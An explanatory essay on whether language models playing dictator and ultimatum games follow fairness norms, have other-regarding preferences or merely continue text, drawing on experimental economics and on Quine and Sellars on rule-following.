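# Whether the distinction between norms and preferences applies to a trained next-token predictor

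## The question: norms, preferences and a model trained to predict text

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and researchers now test them with experiments that economists designed for people, many of which involve money. Suppose a researcher tells a model it has $100 to divide with a stranger, who must accept whatever share the model chooses, and the model offers $50.

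The offer has at least three possible explanations. The model may prefer that the stranger gains, as a generous person would. It may be following a fairness norm that people in this position ought to share evenly. Or it may be continuing the text as such texts usually continue. Stories, advice columns and economics papers about sharing money often describe an even split, so a program that has learned from them will tend to produce one too.

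For a person, the serious explanations are generosity and fairness, and social scientists have ways of telling them apart. It is less clear whether the same distinction applies to a language model, because whatever the model learned about either came only from text.

### Norms and preferences

A norm is a shared standard of what one ought to do in a given kind of situation. Social psychologists call this an injunctive norm and contrast it with a descriptive norm, which is what most people in fact do. The two can differ, as when nearly everyone in a town agrees that drivers should keep to the speed limit but most drivers there exceed it. Here, "norm" without an adjective means an injunctive norm.

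Researchers can measure both norms and preferences in how people divide money. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how socially appropriate each possible gift would be. The ratings rose with each additional unit given and peaked at five units, whether a human or a language model made the division. What people actually give differs from what these participants rated most appropriate. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) takes its human baseline from a 2011 meta-study by Christoph Engel, in which people gave away about 28 per cent of the sum on average. Few people give close to that share, because the average combines those who give nothing with those who give half.

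A preference is an attitude of ranking one outcome above another. Theories differ on what it takes to have one, and much of what follows depends on that. An other-regarding preference concerns what happens to someone else, and the person holds it for its own sake. Someone who gives $50 in the hope of praise has a preference about praise.

Norms and preferences can each motivate an act without the other. A man who dislikes a stranger may give him $50 because he thinks he ought to, and a woman who learns that the stranger is poor may give him $80 although no norm requires it. Economists can also describe the man's choice as a preference by using norm-dependent utility, a formula that subtracts utility for departing from the norm. He then has a preference for complying with the norm, which differs from a preference for the stranger to be better off.

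### What next-token prediction is

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network receives a stretch of text, the context, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If token *i* has the score *z_i*, its probability is

*p_i* = exp(*z_i*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*).

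The training program then looks up the token that came next in the text and computes the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as it approaches 0, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the loss would have been slightly smaller, and moves on to the next token.

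Take the context "She had $100 to share with a stranger. She gave him $", and pretend that only three tokens could follow.

| Possible next token | Score | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

If the text continues with "50", the loss is 0.41 and the weights shift a little. If it continues with "0", the loss is 2.41 and the push on the scores is larger. If, across the whole training text, this context leads to "50" six times in ten, to "30" three times and to "0" once, the probabilities in the table give an average loss of 0.908. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would reduce it to 0.898, the lowest possible average. This kind of training therefore pushes the network's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

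Those frequencies describe what people wrote, not what they do or ought to do. The network learns the typical continuations of a context such as "The fair thing would be to give him $" using the same procedure and loss as for any other context. Statements of a norm, reports of people obeying it and reports of people breaking it are all text to predict, and nothing in the formula marks any of them as a standard to live up to.

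To produce text, a program draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Before applying the softmax, the program divides the scores by a setting called the temperature. A temperature of one leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. Near zero, the program picks the highest-scoring token almost every time, so the network in the table would almost always answer "50", even though it gave that answer a probability of only two-thirds. An experiment's temperature therefore matters, because a low one can produce consistent answers even when the prediction is divided.

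### From base model to assistant

A network that has had only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever document it is given. Given a question about dividing $100, it may write an answer, or it may write a second question, as if the document were an exam paper.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training. They commonly begin by training it on example dialogues with the same loss as before, then change the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes whole answers, people (or a second model trained to imitate their judgements) score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) list caution, helpfulness and politeness among the qualities developers reward this way, and they suspect that the practice makes models more likely to give answers that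 sound fair.

"Next-token predictor" therefore literally describes a base model, but for an assistant it describes only the model's origin. The assistant's network still assigns a probability to every possible next token, but rewards have changed those probabilities, so the one it gives to "50" no longer estimates how often such a text continues with "50". The explanation by text continuation must be amended too, since an assistant may offer half because answers of that sort earned high scores. Post-training also makes one character, or persona, the default speaker, which makes it harder to say whose preference a choice would express.

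### How models play the dictator game

Economists call the experiment in the opening example the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how to divide it with a second player, who is usually anonymous and has no move. In the related ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to be generous. A dictator who cared only about their own money would have no such reason and would keep the whole sum.

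Einwiller and colleagues ran the game on eight assistants from eight developers, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran ten neutral wordings of the instructions ten times each, which gave up to 100 answers per model and setting. The settings varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. Most models' answers centred on an even split in every setting, and DeepSeek's model and Claude 3 Haiku almost always chose it. When models departed from an even split, they tended to give away more than half, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, which more often kept the larger share.

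Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, collected 100 valid answers from each of four models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B gave more than a sample of human players had. GPT-4o gave $50 all 100 times at a temperature of one, whereas people facing the same decision vary widely. A model with even a 3 per cent chance of giving a different amount would produce such a run less than one time in twenty.

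Experiments from 2026 broadly agree, with some clear exceptions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, measured an average gift of 46.4 per cent from Llama-3.1-8B under a neutral prompt. Telling the model to be generous raised the average only to 49.1 per cent, while telling it to be selfish lowered it to 22.1. Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and took 120 answers from most of them. Most of the models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing every time and Llama 4 Maverick usually stayed near zero. (In their version the recipient can refuse, but the dictator then keeps the whole sum, so a low offer remains safe.) Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that none of twelve open-weight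 models had an average gift within five percentage points of the human 28 per cent.

In these later experiments, an even split of the money was common among assistants but far from universal. Most of the models were small, and several date from 2024 or 2025, so the largest systems of 2026 would need to be tested separately.

### Why the game cannot choose among the explanations

Each of the three explanations predicts an offer of $50, so the offer alone can't distinguish between them. Research on people has long faced the same difficulty. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that economists have attributed giving in the dictator game to altruism, fairness norms and concern for self-image. Einwiller and colleagues add possibilities specific to models, such as biases from training or a lack of self-interest, and call the causes "difficult to isolate". If a model has no stake in the money, it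 loses nothing by offering half.

Changing the rules of the game can separate candidate patterns of choice. In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai repeated an earlier experiment with ChatGPT-3.5 but multiplied whatever the dictator gave. If each dollar given becomes four for the stranger, a dictator who wants both to end up with the same amount gives $20, which leaves each with $80. A dictator who cares chiefly about the stranger's gain has reason to give more than before, because each dollar now benefits the stranger more. A model that repeats the familiar choice of giving half still gives $50. But a model might produce any of these patterns because its training text contained them.

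Wording has large effects on a model's answers, but not all of them are evidence of text continuation. When Cook and colleagues asked Llama 4 Scout to advise the dictator, it recommended giving about 1 per cent; when they asked it to play the dictator, it gave about 45 per cent. A faithful norm-follower might change its answer in the same way, because norms attach to roles and an adviser ought to serve the client's interest. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when they wrote the unit as "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin". A difference in roles can't explain this result, and neither a norm of fairness nor any sensible concern for the recipient distinguishes a currency from its abbreviation.

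The reasons that models give for their offers do not settle the question either. In a study by Cook and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi 4 justified offering 40 per cent by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. Gemma 3 justified offering almost nothing by betting that the recipient would take something over nothing. Both arguments fit the ultimatum game, where refusal hurts the proposer. In the game the two models were playing, refusal would have left them with the whole pot. Some of this reasoning probably came from the literature on the ultimatum game, but that does not prove that the offers did too. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that models can explain fairness well in conversation, but that this leaves open how they will act when they have to divide something.

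Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a bolder version of the text explanation. Teo argues that for well-known games, a model retrieves the textbook solution rather than working it out from the payoffs. This would explain Gemma 3's behavior, since the textbook answer for a self-interested dictator is to give zero. It does not explain well the models that give half, including those in Teo's own survey of earlier experiments, which describes models as fairer than people. If those models retrieve anything, they retrieve the even split from some other part of the training text, and Teo would have to explain why that part outweighs the textbooks.

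Results from other games are harder to interpret. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the same GPT-4o that always gave away $50 was willing to accept $1 out of $100 as the second player in an ultimatum game. A person who felt strongly about fairness might well refuse such an offer, but a norm about how to divide money need not require anyone to punish those who break it. A player who favours the other's gain would accept, as would one who wants the dollar.

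### Two questions to keep apart

We can ask whether a language model has preferences at all, and whether any it has could differ from the norms it learned. Experimenters often pass over the first question. Cook and colleagues write that models "don't actually want anything" and then estimate each model's aversion to unequal outcomes from its offers. Wang and colleagues measure "preferences" and also suggest that models may lack any utility function of their own. Both positions are consistent if "preference" means only a pattern in choices, but if it means something more, the estimates don't settle whether models have preferences.

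Some behaviour makes even the modest reading doubtful. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that the second player received 40 points for refusing an offer. One model, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points, which gives little sign that it ranked more points above fewer. R1-Distill, a model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, refused offers of 37 or less in over 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more, as a player who ranked outcomes by points would.

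The question of whether preferences could differ from learned norms arises only for a system that has preferences. In Bin Tareaf's altered game, Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 points and accepted offers of 33 and 37, although it would have earned more by refusing them. People playing the ordinary game tend to refuse offers below about a third of the sum, so the model's choices followed a recorded human pattern. The model may have learned a standard of fairness from people, or it may have reproduced a pattern in its training text without holding any standard. Choices that departed from the learned pattern, and kept doing so when the wording changed, would be clearer evidence of a preference of the model's own. A model might also have preferences by every theory of what preferences are, and still have only those it learned from the norms in its training.

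## How experimental economics separates norm-following from concern for others

Economists first encountered this problem when studying people, and they developed two kinds of theory to explain why people share money with strangers. In one, people care about how the money ends up divided, and in the other they care about doing what is socially appropriate, whatever division results. The ordinary dictator game cannot separate the two, so experimenters have looked for situations in which their predictions differ.

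### Two formulas for the same gift

The best-known formula about outcomes comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. They assumed that people like money but dislike inequality, both when they are behind and when they are ahead. For two players, a person's utility is

*U* = own payoff − α × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0).

The weight α measures the dislike of having less than the other player, and β measures the dislike of having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1 and no larger than α.

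If the pie has size 2 and the dictator keeps *x*, a dictator who keeps at least half is ahead by *x* − (2 − *x*) = 2*x* − 2 and has utility *x* − β(2*x* − 2). Each extra unit kept adds 1 to utility and subtracts 2β. The dictator therefore splits the pie equally if β is above 0.5 and keeps it all if β is below 0.5. Nobody gives away more than half, because that would lose money and put the dictator behind.

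Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, give a formula for the rival theory. If the norm is to share equally, the dictator's utility is

*U*(*x*) = *x* − φ*g*(|*x* − 1|).

Here |*x* − 1| is the distance between what the dictator keeps and what the norm prescribes. The function *g* turns that distance into a cost that rises ever more steeply, and φ, the norm sensitivity, is the weight this person gives to the cost. The simplest choice is to square the distance, so that *g*(*d*) = *d*². Utility is then *x* − φ(*x* − 1)², which is highest where 1 − 2φ(*x* − 1) = 0, or

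*x* = 1 + 1/(2φ),

with a cap at 2, since nobody can keep more than the whole pie. A dictator with φ = 0.5 keeps 2, one with φ = 1 keeps 1.5, and one with φ = 5 keeps 1.1. If the pie is $100, they give the stranger nothing, $25 and $45.

This formula fits the spread of human gifts better than Fehr and Schmidt's, which allows only two answers, but only because it squares the departure from the norm. The dictator's lead over the recipient, 2*x* − 2, is twice the departure from the norm, *x* − 1. Someone who disliked the square of the inequality, with a weight of φ/4, would therefore have the same utility as the norm-follower at every *x* from 0 to 2, and the two people couldn't be distinguished by any number of gifts in this game.

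### Changing the norm while the payoffs stay fixed

In an example from Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, the dictator has earned the pie, and people agree that someone who has earned money may keep it. The norm now prescribes *x* = 2, and utility becomes *x* − φ(2 − *x*)². Keeping everything maximizes money and follows the norm, so every norm-follower does it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula contains only the final payoffs, which are the same as before.

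| Dictator | Keeps if the pie was a windfall | Keeps if the dictator earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-follower, φ = 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Norm-follower, φ = 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Norm-follower, φ = 5 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Inequality-averse, β = 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Inequality-averse, β = 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Norm-following and inequality aversion lead to different choices only among the players who cared most about fairness in the first game. In the second game, the norm-follower with φ = 5 stops giving, while the inequality-averse player with β = 0.6 still splits equally. The selfish players keep everything in both games.

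A defender of the outcome theory could reply that a sensible measure of inequality would account for the dictator's work. That would save the prediction, but which outcomes count as unequal would then depend on a view about who deserves what. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov think this is true of outcome theories in general, because any formula for fairness presupposes some agreement about which division is fair. They regard each such formula as a special case of norm-dependence. It works as long as the norm built into it matches the norm people perceive.

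The norm theory has the opposite weakness, because a researcher who names the norm after seeing the gifts can explain any gift. The theory is testable only with a measure of the norm that does not come from the gifts themselves.

### Measuring the norm separately

Krupka and Weber (2008), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, devised a way to measure social norms. They described a dictator game to 115 people who never played it and asked them to rate every possible choice on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" (scored −1) to "very socially appropriate" (scored +1). They then picked one choice at random and paid a $5 bonus to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. The bonus gave people a reason to report what they expected others to say rather than their own opinion. If a group has a shared standard, the obvious way to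 match the others' ratings is to follow that standard.

In the standard dictator game, the dictator starts with $10 and may give some away. In what Krupka and Weber call the bully version, both players start with $5, and the dictator may give up to $5 or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions. Raters judged the equal split very appropriate and taking everything very inappropriate in both versions, but their ratings of the divisions in between differed between versions. They most often rated leaving the other player with $4 "somewhat appropriate" when the dictator gave $4, and "somewhat inappropriate" when the dictator took $1.

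Krupka and Weber put these ratings into a utility function much like the one above, which adds the value of the money to a weight times the appropriateness of the act. They predicted that more dictators would choose the equal split in the bully version, because every selfish alternative is now rated further below it. Among the remaining dictators, more should take everything, because the splits in between have lost most of their appropriateness.

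They tested this on 91 other people, who made their choices anonymously with real dollar bills in envelopes. Leaving out the nine who gave more than half, 18 per cent chose the equal split in the standard version and 37 per cent in the bully version. Among the rest, the share who left the other player with nothing rose from 41 to 52 per cent, though that difference might well be due to chance. The first prediction held, and the second got weak support. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts no change in either number. Neither theory accounts for the nine generous dictators, since both predict that no one gives more than half.

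### Giving less when the choice can stay hidden

Experiments that let people opt out also provide evidence against a pure concern for outcomes. Krupka and Weber re-examine one by Edward Lazear and colleagues, in which dictators could decline to play. A dictator who declined received the full sum, while the other person received nothing and never learned about the game. The payoffs were the same as if the dictator had played and given nothing, so someone who would share for the sake of the outcome had no reason to decline. Yet 72 per cent declined, and the average gift fell from €1.87 to €0.58.

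In another experiment, by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, people could avoid learning how their choice affected the other player. In the first version, dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other player, and $5 for each, and 74 per cent chose the even split. In the second version, they saw only their own payoffs. A coin flip had assigned the other player's payoffs to the two options, and dictators could click a button to see them for free. Some 44 per cent didn't click, and almost all of those took the $6. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 37 per cent chose the even split.

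Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator in the open version prefers the even payoffs if 5 is greater than 6 − 5β, or when β is above 0.2. Accounting for both results of the coin flip gives the same threshold for clicking the button. The formula therefore implies that everyone who shares in the open version should want to know the payoffs, but many evidently did not want to.

The norm theory does better, given Krupka and Weber's ratings. People rated playing the game and keeping everything at −0.83, but declining to play at 0.08. They rated taking the $6 at −0.66 when the dictator knew the consequences and at 0.19 when the dictator had not looked. People do not condemn evasion much, so dictators lose little by it. But the ratings for declining varied widely, so it is doubtful that people share a norm about it at all.

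These results also fit the theory that people give in order to look good to others or to themselves, since a hidden choice does little damage to anyone's image. The two explanations overlap because, as Kimbrough and Vostroknutov point out, you have to know the norm already to say which acts would harm a reputation. Evidence that favours the norm theory in particular has to come from people who follow a rule when they have nobody to impress or help.

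### Measuring how much a person cares about rules

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov designed a task to separate norm-following from concern for others. A player steers a stick figure along a street with five red traffic lights, each of which turns green five seconds after the figure arrives. The player starts with €8 and loses €0.08 every second. A player who ignores the lights finishes with about €6, and one who waits at all of them finishes with about €4. The instructions include the sentence "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." Walking through a red light carries no penalty, and no one else gains or loses by it. Someone who cared only about money, or only about money and its distribution, would therefore never wait.

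Of the players who read that sentence, 62.5 per cent waited at every light. When the experimenters replaced it with a plain statement that the lights change after five seconds, 12.5 per cent waited at every light. Most of the waiting therefore came from the stated rule, not from habits formed at real traffic lights.

The time a person waits gives a rough estimate of φ, so the theory implies that waiting time should predict generosity wherever a norm of generosity exists. In the dictator game it did so only weakly. Across 67 dictators, the rank correlation between waiting time and the gift was 0.19, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 10% of players who waited longest gave nearly twice as much as the 10% who waited least, but each group had only seven people.

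Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018) got firmer results with a later version of the task. In *A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms*, they asked 1,090 people in five countries to drop balls into either a yellow bucket, which paid 10 cents a ball, or a blue one, which paid 5 cents, and told them the rule was to use the blue one. Among the 180 who also played a dictator game, the correlation between obeying the rule and giving was 0.31. It was 0.51 in the United States and 0.42 in the Netherlands, but only 0.06 in Canada, and they do not explain why Canada differed.

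The task might still measure concern for others if people who obey rules are simply kinder. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tested this with a public goods game, in which four players each have 50 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays half a token to each of the four, so the group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does best by contributing nothing. When the experimenters secretly grouped players by how long they had waited at the lights, groups of rule-followers were still contributing 64 per cent of their tokens in the tenth round, while groups of rule-breakers were contributing 29 per cent. In groups formed at random, contributions fell to just over 40 per cent, and a player's waiting time did not predict how much that player gave.

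The results look more like a norm of contributing as long as others do than like kindness. Rule-followers can sustain such a norm only among themselves, whereas kind people would presumably give more in any group. The direct evidence for this reading, that rule-followers respond more strongly to what others contributed, is statistically marginal.

The evidence that people obey pointless rules is much stronger. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 people, using simplified traffic-light tasks and versions without traffic lights. In the basic versions, between 55 and 70 per cent obeyed, although they were alone and anonymous and obeying cost them about half of what they could have earned. The rate was at the lower end of that range when people first had to answer questions showing that they understood the cost. Gächter and colleagues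 attribute most of the obedience to respect for the rule itself and a wish to do what others do or approve of. Adding consequences for other people raised the rate, but most of the obedience occurred even without those consequences.

φ still has two problems as a measure. First, people may wait at the lights because they think the experimenter wants them to. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept this, but reply that a person who defers to an experimenter's wishes at a cost is showing the sensitivity they set out to measure. Second, the theory treats the norm as common to everyone and φ as personal, but the two are not fully independent. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's later study, rule-breakers and rule-followers agreed that an equal split is the most appropriate, but the rule-breakers judged stingy gifts less harshly, perhaps to excuse themselves.

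### Norm-following as a preference

In these formulas, norm-following is itself a preference, not an alternative to preferences. The norm-follower trades money against compliance at a rate set by φ, and would break the norm if following it cost enough. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov explicitly refer to "preferences for following known social rules".

In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, people have preferences about who ends up with how much, whereas in the norm theory they have preferences about how their own acts relate to a standard. The bully game and the option to decline are good tests of the difference because both change the act without changing the final division. A person could therefore fail both tests of concern for others and still have preferences as strong as anyone's.

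Someone might object that a person who acts from duty does not weigh the duty against money at all. With a very large φ, the formula can reproduce that person's choices, but it can't distinguish an overwhelming desire to comply from a refusal to treat compliance as a matter of desire. That distinction depends on what it takes for a norm to guide someone, which we may not be able to learn from choices alone.

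These experiments therefore cannot show that a language model has norms instead of preferences. If they worked on a model, they would show which kind of preference it has. A system with no preferences would have neither φ nor β to measure.

### A player with nothing to lose

The experiments work on people because people want money. Both formulas build this in by giving the player's own payoff a weight of one. To see how much depends on it, replace *x* with *wx*, where *w* is how much the player values the money. The norm-follower's best choice becomes

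*x* = 1 + *w*/(2φ).

Gifts therefore show only the ratio of *w* to φ. A dictator who keeps 1.1 may care a good deal about both money and the norm, or very little about both. This is tolerable with people, because an experimenter can pay them in cash and assume that *w* does not vary too much between them. When *w* is zero, the best choice for every φ above zero is to keep 1, an even split, whether the player cares about the norm slightly or a great deal.

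Nobody has shown that a language model values the dollars in a prompt, which it will never receive. If it does not, then consistently even splits, such as the 100 out of 100 that Wang and colleagues recorded for GPT-4o, are almost no evidence of how strongly the model holds a norm of fairness. They are also almost no evidence of how strong its inequality aversion is, because when *w* is zero, any β above zero produces an even split. Researchers have fitted Fehr and Schmidt's weights to language models' choices, but they assumed that the models value the money.

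One hypothesis does fare worse once the payoff is gone. A player who wanted only the stranger's gain, and had no use for the money, would hand over all $100. Assistants seldom do that. Even so, they sometimes go past half, as Einwiller and colleagues found, and a variant of the norm formula may explain why. In the version that *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* presents, only departures in the player's own favour carry a cost:

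*u* = *x* − γ(*c* − *c*\*)² if *c* is below *c*\*, and *u* = *x* otherwise.

Here *x* is again the player's own payoff, *c* is how cooperative the act is, *c*\* is the norm and γ has the same role as φ. If the money has no value to the player, all gifts of half or more are equally good, so the player would never give less than half and would have no reason to stop at half. This loosely fits the pattern for most of the models Einwiller and colleagues tested, but other explanations could fit it just as well.

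The rule-following task has the same problem. A person who waits at a red light loses time and money, but a language model loses neither. "The rule is to wait" is also an instruction, and developers train assistants to follow instructions. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov could count deference to the experimenter as norm sensitivity because their players gave up money to follow the rule, in most cases a third of their earnings.

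Points in a game might substitute for money. R1-Distill's choices in Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game followed the points on offer, so an experimenter could test how many points that model would give up to comply with a norm. The prompt would have to avoid telling the model to score as many points as it can, because the model would then be following an instruction when it pursued points, and the experiment would be testing one rule against another.

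Even a satisfactory currency would not rule out the third explanation, text continuation. Stories and advice about earned money differ from those about windfalls, and a network trained on them would learn to continue the two differently. A language model that stopped sharing once the prompt said it had earned the money would therefore fit both the norm theory and text continuation.

### Which norm applies to a language model

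The method also requires a norm that applies to the kind of player under study. Krupka and Weber measured the fairness norm for one person dividing money with another, and people might hold a machine to a different standard. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* used Krupka and Weber's rating method to test this, with one condition in which a person divides the money and another in which that person has delegated the division to a language model.

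Participants rated the equal split as the most appropriate division of £10 in both conditions. But the 1,153 British participants rated eight of the eleven possible divisions, all except gifts of £8, £9 and £10, as less appropriate when a language model made them. The study concludes that people object to ungenerous machines in particular, and ratings did fall more on average for gifts below half than for gifts above it. But the rating for the equal split, which is not ungenerous, fell by about 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, almost as much as the 0.21 drop for a gift of £4. Some participants may simply have disliked leaving such a decision to a machine.

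A second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it would be to reject each offer in the ultimatum game. They thought it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model than from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if it came from a language model. The study's explanation is that a model acting for someone should not give away too much of that person's money. Participants judged rejections by a language model much as they judged rejections by a person, so they seem willing to let a machine enforce fairness on someone's behalf.

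These ratings describe what people expect of a delegate, but in most dictator experiments on language models, the model isn't acting as one. Nobody has established that people share a view about what a machine ought to do with its own money, and without a shared view there is no norm in Krupka and Weber's sense for the model to follow or break. The 2026 study's wording shows how awkward the idea of a machine having its own money is. Its dictator-game instructions introduce the language model as acting for Participant A, but then state that the model "will receive £10" and may keep whatever it does not give away. Some participants may have thought the money would go to Participant A, and others that the model itself would keep it.

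If the money does go to the person, the game has a payoff again, but not for the model, and the *x* in both formulas would stand for what the client receives. A model that kept the whole pie would be serving its client, while one that split it equally would be giving half of the client's money to a stranger. Concern for others could therefore favour either choice, depending on which person the model cared about.

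## Matching a norm, being guided by it and wanting to follow it

Suppose people did agree on how a language model ought to divide $100, and the model's offers complied. It would still be unclear in what sense the model followed the norm. Its offers might merely match what the norm prescribes, a representation of the norm inside the model might be producing them, or the model might want to comply.

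A chess program can be guided by rules without wanting to follow them. It stores the rules of chess and checks each possible move against them, so a programmer who edits the rules will change how it plays. But the program gives up nothing to keep its moves legal, and we can explain those moves without saying that it wants to obey. A person can also want to follow a norm and fail to match it. For example, a tourist who wants to follow local custom might tip generously in a country where tips cause offence.

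### Matching a norm

The American philosopher W. V. Quine separated matching from guidance in a dispute about grammar, in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). For Quine, a system of rules fits speech if it describes the speech truly, and guides speech if it causes it. He imagines two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one system, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of every boy, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, whom neither guides.

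A researcher can show that a model fits a norm just by comparing its choices with what the norm prescribes. GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 of its games, which fits the norm of equal sharing. Its choices fit other rules just as well, such as "give half of what you receive" and "make the two final amounts equal". To tell these rules apart, a researcher needs a different game, such as Dodivers and Rafai's version with multiplied gifts.

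Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar, even if a different one would allow the same sentences. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what the evidence would be. He held that the difference must show up in what speakers are disposed to do, for instance in which inferences they accept. He also objected to simply asking the speakers, because the linguist would be asking them a question he has no test for. Anyone who asks a model whether it gave half out of fairness or out of kindness faces the same problem. Unless the researcher can say what would make either answer true, the reply is mainly evidence of how the model uses the words "fairness" and "kindness".

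In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a consensus that Chomsky answered Quine's arguments, but disagrees with it. A follower of Chomsky can say that the best explanation of all the evidence, including evidence about what happens inside the speaker, may favour one set of rules even when the speaker's sentences alone do not. This argument is more practical to pursue for language models than it was for people in 1970, because researchers can examine and alter a network's internal states.

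### When a norm guides a choice

Quine's standard for guidance is that the person knows the rule and can state it. This is a reasonable test for a schoolboy, who probably learned to speak the foreign language by applying the rules he can recite. It is too easy for a language model to pass, because any capable assistant can state the norm of equal sharing after seeing it many times in its training text, and that ability may have no connection with its offers. When Phi 4 and Gemma 3 explained their offers, their reasons fitted a different game. The causal part of Quine's distinction therefore matters more for models. A norm guides a model if the model represents the norm and that representation helps to produce the choice.

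The most direct test is to tell the model that the norm has changed while keeping the payoffs the same. The prompt might say that people in the town where the game takes place think whoever receives the money should keep it, and find gifts from strangers insulting. A model guided by its representation of the norm should then give less, while one with a fixed habit of answering "50" should not.

The prompt has to give the model information without instructing it. Zhang and colleagues more than halved Llama-3.1-8B's average gift by telling it to be selfish, which shows that the model responds to instructions but provides little evidence about norms. The experiment also needs control prompts, such as one of equal length that describes the town's weather and one that reports a change in an unrelated norm. If those prompts also lower the offer, the model is reacting to wording, as Gemini 2.0 Flash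 did when "BTC" replaced "Bitcoin".

A model could pass this test without holding itself to any norm. An anthropologist who knows a town's norms can predict what the townspeople will do without sharing those norms. Similarly, a model might represent the norm as a fact about the people in the text and write "$0" because a townsperson would. The representation would then guide the model's prediction of someone else's choice, which is hard to distinguish from guiding its own choice when the model only produces text.

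An experimenter could look for a difference by inserting a mistake, such as an offer of $5, into the conversation as though the model had made it, and seeing what comes next. A player that treats equal sharing as a standard for its own conduct has a reason to withdraw the offer, while a pure predictor will continue as people who offer $5 usually do. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, an essay influenced by the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and John Haugeland, argues that genuine rule-following requires resilience. A player that defends any offer attributed to it shows little resilience. Withdrawing the offer would be weaker evidence of rule-following than it seems, however, because people in stories also have second thoughts, and a pure predictor could imitate them.

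### Patterns that exist because of a norm

Sellars described behaviour that matches a rule neither by accident nor because the agent has the rule in mind. *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) starts from a puzzle about learning a language. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, the learner must already understand those rules. Understanding them takes a language, which has rules of its own, so nobody could ever start learning.

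His solution is that behaviour can occur because it belongs to a pattern, even though the one behaving has no idea of the pattern. Honeybees make the turns and wiggles of their dance because dances of that form led earlier bees to food and helped their colonies survive.

Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as functional classification*, describes how adults who know the rules of a language encourage a child's utterances that fit the rules and discourage the rest, until the child's speech shows the pattern. At this stage, only the adults are acting on a rule. Sellars also distinguishes rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how something ought to be. For example, a clock ought to chime on the quarter hour, but only the people who make and repair it can act on that rule.

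Post-training resembles this kind of upbringing. If raters think answers ought to be fair and score fair ones higher, the model will give more of them. The norm then helps to explain the $50 through the raters' beliefs, whether or not the network represents it. Pre-training fits the description less well, because its loss does not favour any norm.

Testing the finished model alone could not show that a norm caused the even split, because that is a fact about the model's history. Researchers would need to train several copies of one base model with raters who hold different norms, then compare the copies' offers. If the offers varied with the raters' norms, the even split would be due to a norm. The model might still neither represent the norm nor want to comply with it.

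### Wanting to follow a norm

The norm-dependent utility function in the previous section includes a preference for compliance but takes the norm as given. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains what such a preference depends on in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She argues that a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a kind of situation and prefer to follow it provided that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to do so, perhaps with penalties for failing. When those expectations fail, people go back to pursuing their own interests.

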